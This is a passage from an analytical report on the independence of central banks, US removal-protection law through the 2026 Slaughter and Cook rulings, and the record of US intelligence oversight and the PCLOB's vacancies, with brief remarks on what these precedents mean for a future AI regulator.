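The score comes from an earlier version of Garriga's data that ends in 2012, so it doesn't reflect the decrees of July 2018, which gave the president sole power to appoint the governor when Turkey moved to a presidential system. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who maintained that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Governor Murat Çetinkaya a year later for refusing to cut them. Erdoğan dismissed the next governor in November 2020, and then Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after the central bank had raised rates.

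The bank then did what Erdoğan wanted. Between September 2021 and February 2023 it cut its main interest rate from 19% to 8.5%, while official inflation rose far above the bank's target, peaking at about 85% in October 2022. Cutting rates when inflation was so high, after the president had removed governors who resisted, is strong evidence of political capture.

After winning reelection in May 2023, Erdoğan appointed a new governor, Hafize Gaye Erkan, and allowed interest rates to rise. They reached 50% in March 2024, and inflation fell to about 44% by the end of that year. Policy improved a great deal, but the bank did not regain its independence, because Erdoğan had changed course by choosing a new governor, as he had before, and could do so again.

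Turkey also shows how hard it is to date a loss of independence. The first dismissal came 18 years after the 2001 reform, but Binder's data record pressure well before that. When Erkan resigned in February 2024 after press reports about a relative's role at the bank, Bolhuis and colleagues coded the change as nonpolitical, partly because a deputy governor took over. That coding is reasonable for one change of governor, but a series of such changes would not mean the bank was free to resist the president.

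### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump has repeatedly demanded lower interest rates from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. In August 2025 he tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on the Fed's board, over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have filed no charges. No president had ever fired a Fed governor, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber, 2026). The Justice Department also tried to investigate the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, over brief testimony about a building renovation. A judge threw out the subpoenas, and the department later dropped the case.

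Trump's choice for chair, Kevin Warsh, took office in May 2026. *Who really controls the Fed board?* (Williams, 2026) reported that Powell stayed on the board as a governor, which left Trump with one fewer seat to fill.

The Fed then went against the president's wishes. In June its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against the cut Trump had demanded (Kuttner 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*). In September it raised rates for the first time in more than three years. Trump stood by Warsh, which a Wall Street Journal report called the clearest sign yet that Warsh had, for now, reset the relationship (quoted in Goddard 2026, *How Warsh Raised Rates Without Drawing Trump’s Ire*).

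These votes are good evidence that the Fed had not been captured by the fall of 2026, but weaker evidence that it would win a serious confrontation. Inflation was a problem during the war with Iran, so any member would have struggled to defend a rate cut, and Trump accepted the September increase. Vogel (2026), in *Wird Kevin Warsh zur "Sockenpuppe" von Donald Trump?*, reported in August that Warsh was apparently holding repeated private talks with the president. Such talks may not have changed any decision, but outsiders can't easily check.

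The attempt to remove Cook continues. The Supreme Court ruled in June that Cook could stay while the lawsuit continued, and in October the White House set up a three-person "committee of inquiry" to advise whether there are grounds to dismiss Cook. Its members are Trump's top economic adviser and two other Trump appointees, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made and said Cook would not attend the hearing under its current terms. In November the two sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit. The hearing has been moved to December 14, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026).

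The measures would classify these events differently. Bolhuis and colleagues' coding rules would probably classify Warsh's appointment as political because it followed months of public friction with Powell, even though the Fed later defied the president. Their data cover only the heads of central banks, so Cook's removal would not appear. If a government removed a head over a similar allegation, their exception for personal scandals could lead them to code a political dismissal as routine. Binder's method would record pressure that the bank resisted, which best fits the evidence so far.

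### When political control is legitimate

Critics of central bank independence argue that unelected officials should not hold so much power. Interest rates affect borrowers and savers differently, and Garriga cites research suggesting that a narrow focus on price stability can affect the distribution of income. The criticism grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks adopted unconventional tools and pursued aims beyond stable prices.

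A common answer is to let elected politicians choose the bank's goals and leave the choice of interest rates to the bank. Scheurer and colleagues similarly argue that a central bank should have clear objectives and answer for its results, but that politicians should not control its day-to-day decisions. The legal indices do not follow this distinction closely. A bank scores higher if its main goal is price stability, so adding employment to its mandate lowers the score even if the legislature never interferes with a decision.

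In 2018, New Zealand's parliament added employment to the central bank's inflation goal and moved decisions from the governor to a committee that included a Treasury representative. Binder expected the bank's score for objectives to fall. But parliament had changed the goal openly and for all future decisions, and a later government restored the single goal in 2023. The Treasury's seat is a greater concern for independence than the employment goal, because it puts a government representative in the meetings where the bank sets rates.

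Political pressure can help a central bank meet its goals. Japan is among the countries where Binder found pressure most often. In 2012 Shinzo Abe campaigned for a 2% inflation target after years of weak or falling prices, and the Bank of Japan adopted the target in January 2013. The standard case for independence assumes that politicians want too much inflation, so it is less convincing when a bank has persistently produced too little.

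Elections complicate the data on governors too. Bolhuis and colleagues count Argentina's 2023 change of governor as political because the president-elect, Javier Milei, picked an ally of the future economy minister. But Milei had campaigned on replacing the peso with the dollar, so voters had been told to expect a radical change in monetary policy. The appointment was political, but it is less clear that it went against the public's wishes.

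The case for political control is strongest when a legislature sets general goals in public, and weakest when a president threatens an official over a particular decision. But a change made lawfully can still be harmful. New Zealand and Argentina both passed laws that gave their central banks broader goals, but Argentina's 2012 reform also made it easier for the government to take money the bank was supposed to protect.

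## Protection from dismissal in the United States, 1935 to 2026

Removal protection is a rule that lets a president dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. It is the main reason Lisa Cook still has her seat at the Federal Reserve, while commissioners President Trump dismissed from other agencies in 2025 lost theirs. The rule matters even when nobody is trying to dismiss anyone, because without it, an official who could lose the job over a single decision has a reason to find out what the president wants before making it.

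The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, was the model for many later agencies. Its 1914 statute provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

### Humphrey's Executor and the agencies built on it

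Congress had first used that wording in 1887, for the Interstate Commerce Commission, but nobody knew whether the courts would accept it. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court ruled that President Wilson could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent, and its reasoning seemed to cover all executive officers. Franklin Roosevelt therefore had good reason to think he could fire William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon after Roosevelt fired him, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

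The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). According to the opinions in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the 1935 Court held that the FTC used no part of the president's executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by recommending remedies. But the FTC also brought charges against companies, which looks a lot like enforcing the law.

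Humphrey was an odd person to benefit from a rule meant to protect impartial experts. He had called the FTC "an instrument of oppression and disturbance and injury" and had close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. Removal protection helps prevent the president from capturing an agency for political ends, but it can also shelter an official who sides with the industry.

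Within weeks of the decision, the House added removal protection to the bill that created the National Labor Relations Board, and a committee report cited the decision as the reason. Dozens of agencies eventually had similar protection, including those that oversee nuclear power and product safety. Others had it only by custom. The statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, does not mention removal, but officials and judges generally assumed that its members had the same protection.

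| Year | Case | Official | What the Court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | *Myers* | Postmaster | The president could dismiss without the Senate's consent |
| 1935 | *Humphrey's Executor* | FTC commissioner | Congress could require a cause |
| 1958 | *Wiener* | Member of a war claims commission | The president needed a cause, though the statute did not mention one |
| 1988 | *Morrison* | Independent counsel investigating senior officials | Congress could require a cause |
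| 2010 | *Free Enterprise Fund* | Members of an accounting oversight board | Congress could not give them a second layer of protection |
| 2020 | *Seila Law* | Sole director of a consumer finance agency | Congress could not require a cause |
| 2026 | *Slaughter* | FTC commissioner | Congress could not require a cause |
| 2026 | *Cook* | Federal Reserve governor | Congress could require a cause |

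The Supreme Court weakened the reasoning of *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) long before it abandoned the result. In 1988 it extended removal protection to a new kind of official, but conceded that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now be considered executive. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to apply *Humphrey's Executor* to new arrangements, but left the FTC's own protection in place. In the 2020 case, three justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, suggested that Congress could fix the constitutional defect in the consumer finance agency by turning it into a commission.

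### The dismissals of 2025

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The dismissal letters described their continued service as inconsistent with the administration's priorities and did not allege neglect or misconduct. Trump also fired Democratic members of other agencies, including ones that protect people from unsafe products and workplace discrimination, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

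Lower courts, bound by the 1935 precedent, ordered the government to reinstate several of them. The Supreme Court suspended those orders, first in May 2025 for members of the labor board and the board that hears civil servants' appeals, then in July for the product safety commission and in September for Slaughter. Justice Elena Kagan objected in July that the majority had "effectively expunged" the 1935 decision through emergency orders, without full argument. The protection had failed in practice about a year before the Court overruled the precedent. By the day of the ruling, only two of the FTC's five seats were filled.

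### Why the Court overruled the precedent

On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against Slaughter by 6–3. Roberts wrote the opinion, and the other five conservative justices joined it, although Clarence Thomas did not join the part that left room for exceptions.

Roberts starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president, who can't carry out the laws without subordinates. He argues that because subordinates use the president's power, the president must be able to dismiss them and so remain responsible for what they do. The first Congress debated the question in 1789, and the Court's majority reads that debate as recognizing a power to dismiss that no statute can limit. The FTC now writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies under about 80 statutes. Roberts concludes that these are executive powers and that the commissioners must therefore answer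 to the president.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, replies that the only removal power the Constitution mentions is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. Parliament could limit even the king's power to dismiss officials. In Sotomayor's reading, the 1789 debate settled only that presidents had some power to dismiss officials, not whether Congress could restrict it. Congress and presidents of both parties had accepted such restrictions for about 140 years.

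The practical case for the ruling is democratic accountability. If a protected commission makes a bad rule, voters can't remove the commissioners, and the president can truthfully say that someone else made the decision. If the president is in charge, voters know whom to blame. Roberts adds that protecting commissioners from the president doesn't remove them from politics, since they may defer to Congress instead. The Pacific Legal Foundation supported the ruling, and its post *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026) describes the protected commissioners as having wide power and no meaningful check.

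That last description is exaggerated. Presidents already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and filled vacancies, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. Fixed terms had not kept new presidents from gaining control of the labor board either. These facts also weaken the claim that the old system kept politics out.

The case against the ruling is that a president who can fire every commissioner can use the agencies to reward friends and punish critics. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, takes this danger seriously. A company that displeases the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and prosecution for breaking a third's rules. Congress may have given these agencies such broad powers only because it expected them to be independent. To take the powers back, it would probably need a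 two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit the powers, whereas Sotomayor would have kept the commissioners' protection from dismissal.

Accountability is a reasonable argument for letting the president dismiss the leaders of an agency that sets national policy on energy or trade. The argument is much weaker for the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from civil servants who say the government dismissed them unlawfully. Its members review the government's decisions, and they now depend on the head of that government for their jobs.

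In the ruling, Roberts writes that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he cites an earlier case that treated investigating and informing as such work. A body that only inspects and reports to Congress might therefore keep its protection from dismissal, but a new AI regulator that can make rules and fine companies probably could not be protected.

### How much Cook settles

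In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day, the Supreme Court kept Cook in office by a 5–4 vote. Roberts again wrote the opinion, this time joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices. The government had not disputed that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors, but it argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct counted as cause for dismissal, and that judges could not keep a governor in office during a lawsuit.

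The majority rejected all three arguments, because any one of them would have made the protection nearly worthless. It held that cause must be substantial, and that courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Otherwise a president could search a governor's past for a pretext. It did not decide whether Cook had committed the alleged mortgage fraud or whether that would be sufficient cause. Cook won because Trump had not explained the evidence or given her a chance to respond, and the Court said he could try again.

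Summaries of the case differ on whether it also settled the constitutional question. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) describes the holding as one about notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the Court also held that the protection is constitutional. A footnote in the opinion supports the second reading by referring to "upholding the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve as currently structured". But the lower courts had not ruled on the constitutional question and neither side had briefed it, which could give a later Court an excuse to reopen it.

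The majority based the exception on history. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks of the United States in 1791 and 1816, and private shareholders chose most of their directors, so the president could not control them. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as part of the same tradition of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. Thomas answered that the early banks had no governmental power and did not officially set monetary policy, whereas the Federal Reserve sets monetary policy and regulates private banks.

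Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, wrote that the two rulings are in "serious tension". *Slaughter* holds that any agency that enforces a law against private parties uses executive power and must answer to the president. The Federal Reserve enforces laws against private parties when it regulates banks. Barrett asks how history can support both a rule without exceptions and an exception, and whether other agencies might qualify for one. The majority gives no test for deciding which agencies qualify, and adds only that its ruling might not cover new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Jones Day (2026) lists the extent of the Federal Reserve's executive power among the open questions.

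Barrett's objection is logically convincing, but the exception may last anyway. Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause economic turmoil, and no similar warning protected the FTC. Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, so the combined result depends on two justices. However, only Thomas called the Federal Reserve's protection unconstitutional. Barrett, Gorsuch and Samuel Alito thought the Court should not have reached the question, so they might not vote to end it.

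Trump called the defeat "strictly procedural" and promised action, News From The States reported. The White House may have learned from the ruling how to dismiss Cook lawfully, provided that the courts accept the cause. Roberts requires only notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, which could be in writing. The opinion mentions a more formal precedent, a "committee of inquiry" that President Taft convened to assess whether there was cause to fire two customs officials.

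At other agencies, the new rule may also reach lower-ranking officers and civil servants. The law firm Jones Day notes that *Slaughter* did not decide their status but gave the government new arguments against their protection. The law professor Gillian Metzger told the ABA Journal that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad. The administration had already extended White House review of new regulations to many independent agencies in 2025, and in early 2026 it made it easier to dismiss people from tens of thousands more government jobs.

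### Inspectors general and the limits of notice

Inspectors general, the investigators inside federal departments, have a weaker safeguard. The president can dismiss them for any reason but must first give Congress 30 days' notice and, since 2022, detailed reasons for each dismissal. The delay is supposed to give legislators time to object.

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight, because if reinstated, Trump could notify Congress and dismiss them again 30 days later.

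Cook and the inspectors general both won on procedural grounds, but only Cook kept the job. A hearing offers some protection when the president must also prove a cause to a court. Notice to Congress works only if enough legislators are willing to impose political consequences for the dismissal, and a president whose party controls both chambers has little reason to expect them. The inspectors general had also been dismissed en masse once before since Congress created the system in 1978. Ronald Reagan removed all the sitting inspectors general in 1981 and later rehired a few.

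### One precedent, many agencies

The record of removal protection before 2025 was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the agencies' protection all depended on the same precedent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 agencies had kept their protection for an average of 60 years. If the agencies were independent, the 3/N rule would limit the risk of losing protection to about 0.2% a year, based on 1,440 agency-years without a loss. An agency would then have at least a 96% chance of keeping its protection for another 20 years. But if the record is counted as one precedent that had lasted 90 years, the risk could be as high as 3.3% a year, and the 20-year chance as low as 51%.

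Even 90 years overstates the evidence for the rule's durability, because presidents rarely tested it. Justice Kagan wrote in *Trump v. Wilcox* that no president since at least the 1950s had tried to remove a member of a classic independent agency without a legitimate reason. The Supreme Court upheld commissioners' protection in 1935 and 1958, then abandoned it at the next serious test. The decades without a challenge are some evidence of the rule's strength if the precedent deterred presidents from trying, but they are weak evidence that it would survive a determined president and a sympathetic Court. The Court's rulings in 2010 and 2020 were a better warning that commissioners could lose their protection than the rule's age was evidence that they would keep it.

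A shared cause also makes it more likely that all the agencies lose their protection. If 20 agencies each have a 1% chance per year of losing it, each has a 61% chance of keeping it for 50 years. If the losses are independent, about 12 agencies will probably still be protected by then, and the chance that all 20 have lost protection is less than one in 100 million. If one court decision would remove protection from all of them at once, that chance is 39%, and creating more agencies under the same precedent would not reduce it.

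The other safeguards within each agency also depended on protection from dismissal. Sotomayor points out that a president who can fire commissioners at will can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, cut short any fixed term, and reduce a commission to a single member. Lewis found that agencies with party limits lasted longer, but that finding covers 1946 to 1997, when *Humphrey's Executor* was in force, so it may not hold for agencies created now.

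The FTC and most of the other agencies that lost their protection are still open and have their powers, so a count of agency terminations would show no failures on June 29, 2026.

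## Intelligence oversight: failures, repairs and empty seats

Outsiders can read the FTC's decisions, so they have a fair chance of noticing if its commissioners start deciding cases to please the president. They have much less evidence for judging intelligence oversight, because most of what the agencies do and most of what their overseers learn is secret. The work is also technical, and overseers get nearly all their information from the agencies they check.

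An AI regulator would face similar conditions. To find out what an unreleased model can do, or whether a company has trained one it hasn't mentioned, inspectors would need the company's own computers, records and engineers. The company would have commercial and security reasons to keep the inspectors' findings confidential. Intelligence oversight is therefore probably the closest precedent, although intelligence agencies belong to the government and a president can order them to cooperate.

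### The system built after 1975

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church investigated the US intelligence agencies and found decades of abuse. The FBI had secretly tried to disrupt political groups, the CIA had opened Americans' mail, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams. Until then, a few senior members of Congress had supervised the agencies informally and asked few questions.

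The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set up a secret court, and the government needs its approval for most intelligence wiretapping inside the country. Inspectors general investigate the agencies from within, though the president can dismiss them and did so at many departments in 2025. In 2004 Congress added a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) to review counterterrorism programs.

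### Five failures

In August 1985 the Reagan administration began selling missiles to Iran through Israel, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. White House staff later passed some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua, whom Congress had barred the government from arming. In January 1986 Reagan ordered the CIA in writing not to tell Congress about the sales. The intelligence committees found out in November, when a Lebanese magazine published the story. In response, Congress gave the CIA a more independent inspector general in 1989 and required presidents, from 1991, to approve covert operations in writing.

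In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without warrants. The White House told four leaders of the intelligence committees that month and the surveillance court's presiding judge in January 2002. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. Congress's repairs in 2008 included legalizing part of the program. Section 702 of the surveillance act now lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, under procedures that the court approves. This collection also picks up messages from Americans who are in contact with those foreigners.

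The 2001 program also collected records of who called whom across most of the United States. The surveillance court began supervising this part in May 2006 and kept approving it. That month, USA Today reported that phone companies were supplying the records, but the government did not confirm it. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order that proved it, and Congress banned bulk collection two years later.

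In January 2014 CIA employees searched computers that Senate Intelligence Committee staff were using to investigate the agency's torture of terrorism suspects. The CIA's director told the committee's leaders about the search within days, but the two sides disagreed about what the CIA had done, and the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, made the dispute public in March. The CIA's inspector general later confirmed that five employees had gained access improperly. A review panel appointed by the director recommended no punishment, and Congress passed no new law.

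The fifth failure involved the FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans. In March 2017 the FBI ran searches on more than 70,000 identifiers connected to people with access to its buildings. The surveillance court ruled in October 2018 that the FBI's procedures were inadequate, and the government released the ruling a year later. The FBI has also admitted to improper searches about people involved in the January 6 riot and people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Congress tightened the rules in 2024 but did not require a warrant for searches for information about Americans.

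| Failure | Began | An overseer knew by | Public knew | Delay until public | Who exposed it | New law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Iran | Aug. 1985 | Nov. 1986 | Nov. 1986 | 15 months | Lebanese magazine | 1989, 1991 |
| Warrantless surveillance | Oct. 2001 | Oct. 2001 | Dec. 2005 | 50 months | New York Times | 2008 |
| Bulk telephone records | Oct. 2001 | May 2006 at the latest | June 2013 | 140 months | NSA contractor | 2015 |
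| Search of Senate computers | Jan. 2014 | Jan. 2014 | March 2014 | 2 months | Committee chair | None |
| Improper FBI searches | March 2017 or earlier | Oct. 2018 at the latest | Oct. 2019 | 31 months | Surveillance court | 2024 |

The median delay before the public found out was 31 months, and the mean was about four years. If the telephone program's delay is counted only from the court's first approval in 2006, it falls to 85 months, but the median stays the same. In the four cases that led to a new law, the first such law came a median of about seven years after the failure began.

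### Overseers who knew and could not act

Some overseers knew about the warrantless surveillance four years before the public did, but secrecy stopped them from doing much about it. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few people briefed, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff, which the rules forbade. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence in a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans, and the director said no. Wyden knew the answer was false but could not say so without revealing classified information.

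The surveillance court knew about the telephone program too, but it normally heard only from the government. It had allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met that standard. The violation had lasted 32 months, and the NSA had described the list inaccurately in its reports to the court. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge in 2013, told the Washington Post that the court could not investigate violations itself and had to rely on the government to report them.

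The Senate's investigation of CIA torture had the same weakness. The CIA had insisted that the committee's staff read its documents at a CIA site, on a network the CIA had built, so CIA employees could search the investigators' files. An AI inspector who could examine a company's models only on the company's own machines would run a similar risk.

### Failures nobody has found

A list of known failures makes exposure look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are still secret. Suppose two failures begin every year for 50 years, and the public learns of one after 2 years and the other after 30. At the end of the 50 years, the public would know of 48 quick cases and 20 slow ones, and 32 failures would still be secret. The average delay among the 68 known failures would be about 10 years, but the average for all 100 would be 16.

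The abuses that the Church Committee investigated took far longer to surface than later ones. The FBI's campaign against political groups began in 1956, and burglars exposed it in 1971 by stealing files from an FBI office. The CIA's mail opening lasted about 22 years before the press reported it, and the telegram program about 30. The median delay for these three was 22 years, compared with less than three for the five later failures. Better oversight could explain some of the improvement, but nobody can yet tell how much of it is real, because a failure that began in 2005 and took 22 years to surface would still be unknown until 2027.

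### The case that oversight worked

Defenders of the system can point out that overseers, including a court that had no equivalent before 1975, found or confirmed several of these failures themselves. Justice Department lawyers reported the NSA's violations to the court in 2009, and the court restricted searches of the records until the NSA had fixed the problem. Government reviewers and the court also exposed the FBI's improper searches.

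The privacy board's investigation of the telephone program is probably the best example of a successful repair. *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* (Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, 2025) reports that the Board questioned whether the program was legal and found no attack that the program had prevented, though intelligence officials had often claimed otherwise. The Board's chair said its early inquiries had led the government to declassify more than 100 facts. Congress relied on the findings when it banned bulk collection, and in 2015 a federal appeals court agreed with the Board that the law did not authorize the program.

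The FBI also searched Section 702 data for Americans' information much less often after 2023. Nextgov/FCW reported more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. These totals don't show how many searches were improper, so they are only indirect evidence that compliance improved.

Overseers may also have prevented abuses that nobody outside has heard about. When an agency drops a plan because its lawyers expect the court to reject it, there is no public record, so secrecy hides some successes as well as failures.

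Overseers seem to have been fairly good at catching agencies that broke the rules of a known program. They were much worse at stopping a program that the president wanted and only a few of them knew about. A magazine, a newspaper and a contractor exposed the three largest failures, and the Board began investigating the telephone records only after Snowden's leak.

### The privacy board's empty seats

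The Board has existed in law since December 2004. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. It was originally part of the White House, and its members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 the White House made more than 200 changes to the Board's first annual report to Congress, including deleting a passage on programs that might intrude on civil liberties. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. Congress responded in August 2007 by making the Board an independent agency, giving members six-year terms and limiting each party to three seats, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

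That reform fixed one failure but helped to cause another. The old members left in January 2008, and the new Board had no members until August 2012. President Obama took nearly two years to start naming nominees, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that his first two nominees would not have made a quorum even if the Senate had confirmed them.

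The dates below come mainly from the months of service listed in PCLOB's *Board Members*. Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez date the first loss of a quorum to 2007, but three members of the original Board served until January 2008.

| Period | Able to act? | Months | How the period ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 2004 – March 2006 | No | 15 | First members took office |
| March 2006 – Jan. 2008 | Yes, under the White House | 22 | New law replaced the Board |
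| Jan. 2008 – Aug. 2012 | No | 55 | Senate confirmed four members |
| Aug. 2012 – Jan. 2017 | Yes | 53 | Resignation, retirement and an expired term |
| Jan. 2017 – Oct. 2018 | No | 21 | Three new members joined |
| Oct. 2018 – July 2021 | Yes | 33 | Three members left within seven months |
| July 2021 – Feb. 2022 | No | 7 | Two new members joined |
| Feb. 2022 – Jan. 2025 | Yes | 35 | President dismissed members |
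| Jan. 2025 – Dec. 2026 | No | 23 so far | |

The Board has had a quorum for 143 of its 264 months, or 54%. It has had both a quorum and a chair while independent of the White House for about 105 months, or 40%.

These dates give a rough estimate of how quickly dormancy starts and ends. The Board lost its quorum four times in about 12 years of having one, a rate of 34% a year. It gained or regained one four times in about 10 years without one, a rate of 40% a year. At a constant 34% a year, a board with a quorum would have only about a one-in-four chance of keeping it through a four-year presidential term. Four events are too few for a precise estimate, and the risk isn't constant because terms expire on known dates, but losing a quorum is clearly not a rare accident.

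Dismissals caused only one of the four losses, the one in 2025. Congress caused the first with its own reform, and in 2017 and 2021 members left and nobody replaced them in time. Stronger removal protection would have prevented the 2025 loss but none of the earlier ones. A president who dislikes the Board can leave seats empty by not nominating anyone, and the Senate can do the same by not voting on nominees. Even before the 2025 dismissals, one seat had been vacant for over a year, and the Senate had not acted on a nomination made in June 2024.

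The Board's usefulness has also depended on luck. Its first full-time chair, David Medine, took office on May 27, 2013, nine days before the first article based on Snowden's documents. If the leak had come a year earlier, the Board would have had no members to investigate it. In 2015 Medine suggested that the Board could oversee the government's targeted killings, and members of Congress soon proposed limits on its authority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Boin and colleagues found a similar reaction when agencies changed their missions without waiting for legislation.

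### What a board can do without a quorum

The Intercept (2017) reported, citing staff emails from early 2017, that the Board could no longer start new oversight projects, make formal recommendations, hold public meetings or send Congress its twice-yearly reports. Staff could continue existing investigations, and the remaining member could speak in a personal capacity. The Board finished some classified reports before it lost its quorum, but did not publish a promised report on surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection abroad. It later lost its executive director and could not hire staff. Gregory Nojeim called the Board "comatose" in The Day's *Watchdog board that keeps eye on US intelligence agencies barely functions*.

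Congress renewed Section 702 in January 2018, in the middle of that gap. When the law next came up for renewal in 2024, the Board had a quorum and had published a long report on the law. In 2026 the Board again had no quorum.

The Board had prepared better for the latest gap. In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, it adopted a policy that allows staff to keep issuing reports without one. Beth Williams, the only member left after the dismissals, said in February 2025 that the Board was "open for business" and in a stronger position than in earlier gaps. Brookings noted that staff could still report on Section 702 because the Board had opened that project before losing its quorum.

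The staff report came out in April 2026, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire. It praised the program's value and found that recent reforms had improved compliance, but warned that the drop in FBI searches might mean agents were missing threats. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology dismissed it as "a BethCLOB report". Congress was still negotiating an extension in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*).

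The reforms may well have worked, so a favorable report isn't proof of capture. A later staff report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor and did little to guide its resources, a finding that a captured body would be unlikely to publish. But after the Board's membership changed, readers could no longer learn from its reports where members disagreed. In 2023 a three-member majority had recommended that the surveillance court approve FBI searches for Americans' information, and Williams had dissented. The dismissals removed the last of that majority, leaving only Williams. By law, the Board's reports to Congress must include minority views, but a Board with one member has none. Similarly, the only member left in 2017 was Elisebeth Collins, who had dissented from the finding that the telephone program was illegal.

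Other safeguards relied on the Board. In 2023 the European Commission decided that companies could send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because the Board would review how intelligence agencies handled the data. In October 2024, according to Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, the Commission said it would closely watch the Board's reports and vacancies. Three months later the Board could no longer issue reports in its own name.

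### The dismissals and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, the White House emailed the Board's three Democratic members, telling them to resign by January 23 or be dismissed. None of them resigned. Just Security's *"Fired" Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) dates the dismissals to January 22, but Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez date them to January 27. The chair's time on the Board was due to end that week, but her departure alone would have left a quorum of three.

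The other two, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued in February. Their case was weaker than the FTC commissioners' in one respect, because the Board's statute does not mention removal. In 2007 Congress deleted the words that let the president dismiss members at will, but put nothing in their place. Reggie Walton, the former surveillance court judge, ruled for LeBlanc and Felten on May 21. He concluded from the Board's structure and purpose that Congress meant to protect its members, and ordered the government to treat the two men as still in office.

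On July 1 three appeals judges suspended that order. In the D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), they wrote that Congress must use clear language to limit a president's power to dismiss officials. Courts had inferred such a limit only for bodies that decide cases, and the Board analyzes and advises. The judges accepted that the Board would lack a quorum, but noted that the Supreme Court had suspended similar orders despite the same objection.

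The appeals court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The June 2026 ruling weakens the dismissed members' case, but its exception for bodies that help Congress with its own work might cover the Board. Eleven members of Congress had already made a similar argument in the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), which describes how legislators use the Board's investigations to write surveillance law.

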